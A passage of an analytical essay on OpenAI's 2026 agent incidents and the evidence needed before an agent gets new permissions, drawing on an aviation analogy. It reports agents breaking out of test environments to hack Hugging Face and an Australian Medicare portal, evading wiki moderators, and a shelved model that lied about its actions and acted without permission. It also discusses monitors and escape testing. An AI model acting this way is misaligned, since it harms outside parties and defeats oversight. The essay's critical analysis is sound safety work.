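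Agents got onto the internet to look for solutions to these tasks instead of giving up, and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might have some. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have counted, so the later hacking gained them nothing. They had read that the public version of the test also checked how a model obtained its answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

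The following dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report, and from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

- Late May: an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
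- 5 July: the agents' activity had crashed an internal service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started blocking the routes it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July.
- 8 July: agents found another way onto the internet.
- 9 July: OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work.
- 11 to 13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face, which had caught and contained the attack, announced it without knowing who was responsible.
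- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 to 21 July: a new alert led OpenAI's investigators to their own agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later.

OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first sighting and the breach. The leaders responsible for responding on 5 July didn't know about the message exchange or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

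So the person who notices a problem also has to recognise that it matters and be able to stop the work. To address this, OpenAI now expects safety, security and research staff to pause an activity when a monitor alerts them to a serious problem, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. Under that rule, the alert of 27 June would probably have stopped the test.

OpenAI also believes that better monitoring would have helped. Its monitors that read a model's reasoning as it works weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that their current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it had used its investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising this sort of behaviour, so the estimate may partly reflect a test on an attack it had already studied, like the Operator monitor's 99% score.

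### What the Hugging Face breach means for customers

The agents did this in a hacking test, not a consumer product, and without the instructions, filters and reviewing model that surround ChatGPT. When OpenAI later added ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software to the same test, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell, sometimes by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer over records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The breach did not affect customers' data. The agents' behaviour in July is a poor guide to how often Work attacks other people's servers.

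The unreleased research model did most of the hacking, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind Work, reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. Work's customers were therefore using a model that could do such things, and they depended on the safeguards around it to prevent them. The hundredfold figure is good evidence that those safeguards help when nobody is trying to defeat them, but it isn't evidence about how they perform against a prompt injection written to get past them.

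OpenAI was monitoring its own systems, on its own servers, with nobody's privacy to protect, and a victim still discovered the breach first. This should lower estimates of how quickly OpenAI would notice a subtle theft from a customer.

### An ordinary research task

The Medicare breach did less damage, but it may be more relevant to consumer agents because the OpenAI agent involved had an ordinary task, researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

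A customer could easily give Work the same assignment, a question about health spending. Nobody had asked this agent to find security flaws, and no attacker had hidden instructions in a webpage. OpenAI described the Hugging Face incident as an outlier that arose from an unusual combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents. The health spending question is much closer to normal use.

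The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards that public models have, so the breach doesn't show that Work would have done the same. But the breach makes it harder to argue that only hacking tests lead to hacking. It also fits what OpenAI had already seen when its staff used Sol, which sometimes treated an action as allowed because nobody had forbidden it.

The breach happened on 18 June, US time. OpenAI had logged it by 12 August, after searching what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It first tried to alert the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, Australian time, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. That was 83 days after the breach and at least four weeks after OpenAI had logged it. Agency staff opened the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after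 the email arrived.

Australia's systems had missed the breach too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, and he criticised the late notice, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and that OpenAI's response was "not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email, and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts first.

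By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. It had also told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents. It was spending over $500,000 a day on the search, which used about 7,000 dedicated chips to go through some 50 petabytes of records.

About a hundred organisations among billions of runs is a very low rate, probably below one per ten million. But OpenAI had cut many of those runs off from the internet, which gave the agents much less opportunity to harm an outsider. The rate among runs that could reach a website must be higher, and OpenAI hasn't published it. A low rate also isn't very reassuring for a popular product. If ten million people each gave an agent ten tasks a week, one incident per ten million tasks would mean ten incidents a week.

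Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew of the June breach until OpenAI reread old records on an enormous scale. The records it described were from training and evaluation, and a similar search through customers' sessions would raise serious privacy problems. Without one, the absence of known break-ins by customers' agents is rather like the absence of known break-ins by research agents in early July, before the June breach was found.

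### The wiki

Outsiders uncovered one episode that OpenAI had kept to itself. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The posts dated back to mid-May. When the moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to help the others find a backup page.

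The posts stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers inferred staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. If that's right, OpenAI contained the problem but told nobody. OpenAI explained that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It promised a framework for deciding when to disclose such incidents. A few days later, researchers said the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

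The incidents' similarity is a poor reason not to disclose them, because someone judging whether an agent is safe needs to know how many there were as well as what kinds. A dozen break-ins with the same cause are strong evidence that the first was not a fluke.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's responses to these incidents interrupted its training and used computing power. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In August, in a statement quoted by Constellation Research, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also began to require monitoring for all training and tests in which models as capable as Sol use tools. It estimated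 that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

During the August pause, OpenAI worked on the security of its research systems. On 20 September, a research model nevertheless exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents escaped in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

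After this exercise, OpenAI said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would detect.

In late September, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If the report is accurate, this is the clearest case of OpenAI finding a dangerous tendency in time, because the tests concerned the same problem that had occurred over the summer and no customer received the model.

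The decisions between October and December mostly concerned research. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI had substantially increased the share of its computing power used to make models behave as intended, to a "low double-digit percentage". He also said that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which Australia is considering. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

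### What OpenAI kept releasing

The pauses didn't extend to the permissions of customers' agents. On 23 September, three days into the September pause, OpenAI let business customers use Work by voice, including for tasks in a browser. On 29 September it added shared team tasks that can start on a schedule or when something happens, and began rolling out a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, for Work. A smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, followed on 26 October. Administrators had to enable some of these features, and OpenAI gave them several new controls in the same weeks. Its notes from 9 September to 26 October don't record it withdrawing any agent permission on safety grounds.

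OpenAI wrote in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its research settings differ from the ones in which customers use its models, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. It can therefore argue that a failure in a research setting isn't usually a reason to withdraw models it has already released.

The analogy between a prototype and a car on sale is weaker because the same model filled both roles. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack while customers were using it in Work. OpenAI would have to answer that the product's safeguards make the difference, and its own figures support that answer. But then extending the product's permissions calls for evidence about those safeguards in particular, and OpenAI published no catch rate for the automatic reviewer when it launched Work.

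### Did the policy work?

Supporters can point out that the most capable models failed inside OpenAI before customers had them. OpenAI investigated, published unflattering accounts, made a considerable sacrifice by delaying its own research, and shelved a release. It would have done little of this if it had ignored what it learned.

They can also fairly say that no safety policy prevents every incident, and that a policy should get credit for how an organisation reacts to one. Between May and September, OpenAI went from letting a test continue after an alert to pausing its most capable models when one of them got limited internet access.

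Critics reply that OpenAI learned much of this from incidents that harmed outsiders. OpenAI had told Operator's red-teamers to avoid tasks that could do real harm on the live internet. Eighteen months later, agents in its own tests broke into Hugging Face, which reported the attack to the police before it knew the source. Moderators of a German wiki spent part of their summer deleting an AI company's posts. None of these outsiders had agreed to take part in a staged release, and some heard from OpenAI only after months or after a journalist had called.

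The critics also have a good point about prediction. Before the summer, OpenAI's consumer agents had shown little sign of trouble, and its internal monitoring had found little. The newsletter AiNews reported that a system monitoring OpenAI's own coding agents had reviewed tens of millions of records over about five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered the highest-level alert.

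That level was for rare cases such as coherent scheming, so the record was accurate, but it covered only coding work by staff. The Hugging Face attack came from tests that this kind of monitoring didn't reach. Someone who had taken those five months as evidence about OpenAI's agents in general would have been badly surprised in July.

The number of disasters in the spring was not unusual, so less serious incidents were a better guide to the danger. By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases of AI agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and took steps to conceal something. A person reading about such incidents could have guessed what kind of trouble was coming, though not its scale.

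Supporters are right that the incidents changed how OpenAI trains, tests and monitors its models, and apparently stopped one release. There is much less evidence that the incidents changed how quickly OpenAI extends the permissions of agents already on sale, which is the decision iterative deployment is supposed to inform.

### Which lessons needed the public?

CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent required a finished product and a skilled team, but no customers. OpenAI's automated attacker did not need customers to find injections in Atlas either, because it tests attacks in a simulator. OpenAI could have delayed Atlas until this testing was done. A two-month delay would have been a small sacrifice, although OpenAI may not have known in October how useful the attacker would be.

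Public release attracts researchers whom OpenAI wouldn't have thought to invite to a private test. Rehberger, Radware and Check Point all found attacks that OpenAI had missed, and a product with few users would have interested them less. But researchers only need an account to test the agent, so OpenAI could give a few hundred of them early access and a reward for each flaw, then wait a month before offering it to everyone else.

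The long-running model is the best argument for some kind of deployment, because OpenAI's tests had missed its behaviour. The behaviour emerged when people gave the model difficult problems and let it run, though a few staff were enough to reveal it.

The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents and the September escape all happened before any release. OpenAI could probably have found some of the holes in its research systems sooner if it had set agents to look for ways out in April, as it did in September. But earlier models had tried to get round their limits and given up, so a test in April with weaker agents might have found nothing. OpenAI had no model good enough to find the holes until it had one that could also exploit them.

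More testing before release is therefore not a safe alternative in itself. Testing led to the hack of Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI disclosed two more incidents in which its models had reached the public internet during security tests by outside organisations. One test deliberately allowed internet access, and the other was supposed to be isolated. A company that tests powerful agents before release has to contain them during the tests, and in 2026 OpenAI couldn't yet do so reliably.

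OpenAI can learn some other things only from wide public use, such as how vague customers' requests become once they trust an agent, whether they still read the two-hundredth confirmation, and what criminals send them. OpenAI had eighteen months of such experience between the launches of Operator and Work, and much of the case for releasing agents early depends on the value of such experience. In that time, OpenAI published no figure for how often customers refused a bad action when an agent asked them to approve it.

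## What evidence would justify the next permission?

The best reason to give an agent a new permission is a technical limit that keeps the worst outcome out of its reach. Without one, the next best is that skilled outsiders have tried to abuse that particular permission and mostly failed. From most to least informative, the kinds of evidence are:

1. Hard technical limits, which can rule out a harm whatever the model does.
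2. Independent adaptive tests of the new permission, which measure how far a skilled attacker gets.
3. Near-miss rates with known exposure, which measure how often the agent goes wrong in use.
4. In-house test scores, which help to compare one version with the next.
5. A clean public record, which rules out frequent and conspicuous harm.

### Why this order, and when to change it

Hard limits come first because they still work after an attacker has fooled the model. If the mail server delivers the agent's messages only to people the user already knows, a hidden instruction to write to a stranger fails even if the agent follows it. An untested limit deserves much less trust, because Check Point got data out of an environment that supposedly had no internet access, and OpenAI's own agents escaped from theirs. Limits also make an agent less useful, which OpenAI accepted when it turned off whole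 features in Lockdown Mode.

Independent tests are stronger evidence than near misses because testers can try attacks that may not occur in ordinary use. The testers have to be skilled, and they have to attack the permission in question. Google's weaker attackers never beat Gemini 4 Argon, but a copy of Argon did. Outside testers also need to be free to publish their findings. METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

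For mistakes without an attacker, near misses are better evidence than outside tests, because no tester can recreate the variety of real inboxes. But OpenAI has to count them properly. The blogger thezvi argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that a misaligned action should count as an incident as soon as the model intends or attempts it, even if a safeguard stops it. Otherwise, better safeguards would lower the incident count and hide that the model was getting worse.

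In-house scores deserve more weight when they are bad. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so its decision to shelve the model over its own results is convincing evidence that the problems were real. According to Wall Street Journal reporting that thezvi quotes, the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and went ahead without asking the user's permission. Both faults would matter in an agent that sends email unsupervised.

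A clean public record is stronger evidence when customers would notice the harm and criminals wouldn't profit from it, as when an agent orders the wrong groceries. Confirmed harm is stronger evidence than a clean record. A million sessions without a reported theft may do little to justify a permission, but one confirmed theft could be enough to withdraw it.

### Twin-engine aircraft

Aviation regulators have already widened a permission in steps. Unless it authorises otherwise, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires two-engine airliners to stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. Airlines wanted more direct routes over oceans. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the limit rose to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988.

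The FAA's *Appendix K* sets the engine-shutdown rates that an aircraft type must now meet. The last column shows the experience that the FAA's earlier guidance required of an airline.

| Maximum distance from an airport | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's own experience |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 or fewer | 12 months with that aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 or fewer | 12 months of flying at 120 minutes |
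| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 or fewer | Existing 180-minute approval, for the 207-minute routes |

An aircraft type seeking approval on its service record normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours. The 120-minute limit allows about 12 shutdowns in that time, and the 180-minute limit allows 5. An engine with a true rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, which just meets the 120-minute limit, would have 5 or fewer only about 1.5% of the time. So the record is long enough to distinguish an engine that meets the 180-minute limit from one that meets only the 120-minute limit.

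This works because the FAA counts engine shutdowns instead of crashes. A twin-engine aircraft can land safely on one engine, so most shutdowns are near misses, and they happen often enough to measure. Manufacturers also have to list cases where an engine kept running but didn't deliver the right thrust. They generally have to show they have fixed the cause of each event, unless the fleet's shutdown rate is already low enough.

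The FAA also required more reliable engines before allowing longer diversions. Extending the limit from 120 to 180 minutes gives the remaining engine 50% more time to fail, but the permitted shutdown rate is 60% lower. If the engines fail independently, the chance of losing the second one during the longest permitted diversion falls from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 17,000. OpenAI did nearly the reverse with ChatGPT agent, giving it more access than its predecessor even though it scored worse at resisting data theft.

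Besides reliable engines, an aircraft needs three independent sources of electrical power and cargo fire suppression that lasts for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes. After approval, the FAA monitors the engine shutdown rate across the world fleet and can withdraw permission if it gets too high. The standard can also become stricter. For 120-minute aircraft, the allowed rate drops to 0.02 once all operators have made the required corrections, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile.

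The record of extended twin-engine flights gives some support to iterative deployment. These flights increased from under 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level.

The FAA also faced an argument from a clean record when it proposed extending some of the rules to aircraft with three or four engines. Operators objected that 35 years of experience showed the rules were unnecessary. The agency replied that more flights were crossing remote regions such as the Arctic and that diversion airports were disappearing. The old record came partly from easier routes, just as an agent's record of reading email comes from an easier task than sending it.

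The comparison with agents fails in important ways. Engines don't face adversaries, so last year's shutdown rate predicts next year's much better than a past attack success rate predicts a future one. Pilots also notice when an engine stops, and the law requires that it be reported, whereas a stolen email may go unnoticed and unreported.

OpenAI also replaces its models far more often than airlines replace their engines. The FAA introduced a way to approve new aircraft without a service record, starting with the Boeing 777. The manufacturer must show that it has removed the known flaws of its earlier designs, test the aircraft heavily, and track and fix problems before and after approval. A mixed route requires only 15,000 engine-hours in service but keeps most of the testing. Either route would suit an agent better than waiting a year for each new model, provided the tests included attacks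 on the agent.

### A safety case for a permission

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to the context in which a system is deployed. A good argument for letting an agent reply to the user's colleagues may be a poor one for letting it write to strangers, even with the same model.

OpenAI has started to apply the idea to training decisions rather than permissions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expressed doubt that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

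The proposal includes some good ways to challenge the team making the case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, reports that a colleague from outside that team would write a dissent looking for flaws in the case, and the training team would have to respond. Each senior leader reviewing the case could veto the training run. Auditors would get enough access to check the claims, and OpenAI would have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem invalidated the case.

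OpenAI could apply all of this to a new permission, but its proposed guidelines don't. They cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. So they don't require a safety case before an agent is allowed to send email unsupervised.

Two other OpenAI documents come closer. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI says it checks at each stage whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. That is the right thing to check before adding a permission too, but OpenAI adds many permissions to models that customers already have, and a review tied to a model's release wouldn't necessarily catch them. OpenAI's *Frontier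 Governance Framework* does cover models in customers' hands, but it addresses catastrophic and systemic risks, not smaller harms such as a stolen password-reset email.

A safety case for a permission would need to specify exactly what is permitted, what harms it could cause and how often each would be tolerable. It would then set out the limits and test results that support those rates, how much exposure the results are based on, and what would make OpenAI revoke the permission. thezvi worries about safety cases that work by listing risks, and doubts that OpenAI's guidelines would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. A list leaves out whatever nobody thought of, which is a good reason to let outsiders attack the finished product without one.

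### A hypothetical decision: email without confirmation

Suppose OpenAI wanted to let its agent send email without asking first. The figures in this example are invented, apart from one test score.

The main harm is that the agent sends private information to someone the user wouldn't have approved. OpenAI might decide to tolerate one such mistake per 100,000 sessions (unattended passes through the inbox) and one theft by an attacker per million. If a million people each ran one session a day, this would mean about ten misdirected messages and one theft a day. OpenAI would have to say publicly that it considered this acceptable.

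At first, the mail server would let the agent send an email without confirmation only if it had no attachments and went to people the user had written to before. A fake delivery notice could then no longer get the agent to send a password-reset email to a stranger. But the agent could still send a medical result to the wrong colleague, and a criminal who had taken over a friend's account could still receive a reply.

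The evidence for the remaining risks would come in three stages:

| Stage | What happens | Size | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow trial | The agent marks messages it would have sent by itself, but still asks | 500,000 sessions | No detected draft that would have leaked private information |
| Outside attack test | Independent testers attack the finished product | 1,000 different attacks | At most 4 successes |
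| Live trial | The agent sends without asking, and volunteers get a daily list of what it sent | 1 million sessions | No detected leak |

In the shadow trial, a user who refuses a bad draft has recorded a near miss at no cost. OpenAI would need to know how many bad drafts users approve without noticing, so it would plant some in the volunteers' queues and block them from going out. If the volunteers caught 600 of 1,000, the detection probability would be about 60%. By the rule of three, showing that leaks occur in at most one session in 100,000 would take:

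3 ÷ (0.00001 × 0.6) = 500,000 sessions

If the trial turned up one dangerous draft, OpenAI could extend it to about 790,000 sessions and reach the same conclusion, provided no more appeared. Fifty thousand volunteers running one session a day would complete 500,000 in ten days. An agent that wrote a dangerous draft once in 1,000 sessions would fail much sooner, because users would catch about three of the roughly five such drafts in the first 5,000 sessions.

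This assumes that sessions are independent. In the worst case, all ten of a volunteer's sessions would succeed or fail together, and the trial would show only that mistakes affect fewer than about one user in 10,000. OpenAI should therefore recruit people with very different inboxes, and more of them if failures cluster.

Theft needs a separate calculation. If one session in 10,000 contains a real attack, a limit of one theft per million sessions means that at most 1% of attacks may succeed. Suppose OpenAI tried to show this from its record with customers, who traced only a tenth of thefts to the agent. It would need:

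3 ÷ (0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.1) = 30 million sessions

Testers can produce equivalent evidence with 300 attacks, because every trial contains an attack and they can see whether it worked. This is the main reason to rank independent testing so far above a clean record. The testers would have to know the defences, practise against them, and use attacks that differ in more than their wording.

Requiring no successes in 300 attacks would be a harsh standard, however. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of attempts. If the product's other safeguards independently stopped nine in ten of those successful attacks, the rate would fall to about 0.38%, well below the limit, but the product would still pass only about a third of the time. If the test instead used 1,000 attacks and allowed up to 4 successes, the same product would pass about two-thirds of the time, and a product with a true rate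 of 1% would pass less than 3% of the time.

In the live trial, removing the confirmation would also remove the best way of detecting mistakes, because users would no longer see drafts. OpenAI would have to measure the detection rate again by planting entries in the daily lists. If volunteers spotted 30% of them, the trial would need a million sessions, or 20 days with the same volunteers.

OpenAI would also decide beforehand what would reverse the permission. It could restore confirmations for everyone after four detected leaks within a million sessions. An agent with twice the allowed error rate would reach that threshold about 85% of the time, while one with a tenth of the allowed rate would almost never reach it. The trial would continue after one to three leaks. A single unconfirmed message to a forbidden recipient should stop the trial at once, because it would mean the hard limit had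 failed.

The permission would also lapse if attacks became more common. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack, a 1% success rate would produce ten times as many thefts as OpenAI had agreed to tolerate, even if the agent hadn't changed. OpenAI would have to repeat the attack test and at least part of the shadow trial for a new model.

### Would these standards stop useful products?

One objection is that people don't treat human assistants this way. They give an assistant access to their inbox after an interview and a couple of references, even though human assistants also fall for phishing emails. An assistant who sent one private message in 100,000 to the wrong person would seem remarkably careful. Email programs also forward messages automatically, and nobody writes a safety case for them.

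A weakness in an agent affects everyone who uses it, whereas a human assistant's mistake usually affects one employer. An attacker can test an email on their own account before sending it to a million people. An agent may also follow instructions in the messages it reads, which an ordinary forwarding rule doesn't do, though such a rule can still cause damage. These differences justify asking for more evidence, though not for every permission.

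Every month of delay also deprives users of time that a useful agent would have saved. In the example, the two trials would take about a month and involve a number of people equal to 0.5% of the weekly users that OpenAI claimed for Work and Codex in July. OpenAI could manage that, and it already accepts that its new safety requirements slow its model releases. A small company might not find 50,000 volunteers, but it could instead set tighter limits on what the agent may send, or keep the confirmation.

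The evidence required should depend on how bad a harm is and whether anyone can undo it. OpenAI already reasons this way about extreme risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are, among other things, severe and "instantaneous or irremediable". Aviation regulators scale their demands too. The FAA required no minimum experience from airlines for 75-minute flights, and it exempted cargo aircraft with more than two engines from most of the 2007 rule because it couldn't justify the cost.

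For an agent in an inbox, the scale might look like this:

| Permission without confirmation | Worst likely harm | Can the user undo it? | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive newsletters | A missed message | Yes, within minutes | In-house tests and customers' complaints |
| Reply to known contacts | Private information reaches the wrong acquaintance | No, but the damage is usually limited | The limits and trials in the example |
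| Write to anyone, with access to every message | Criminals take over the user's accounts | Often not | Much stronger outside tests, and limits on what can leave the mailbox |
| Pay a new recipient | The user loses their savings | Often not | A low spending cap that the bank enforces, or no permission |

Making an action easier to undo often takes less work than proving it safe. If OpenAI held each email for ten minutes before sending it, a user at their desk could stop a bad one, and OpenAI could then reasonably accept a weaker test result. The delay wouldn't help if the agent worked while the user was asleep. During those hours, OpenAI could hold any message containing private information until the user woke up and approved it.
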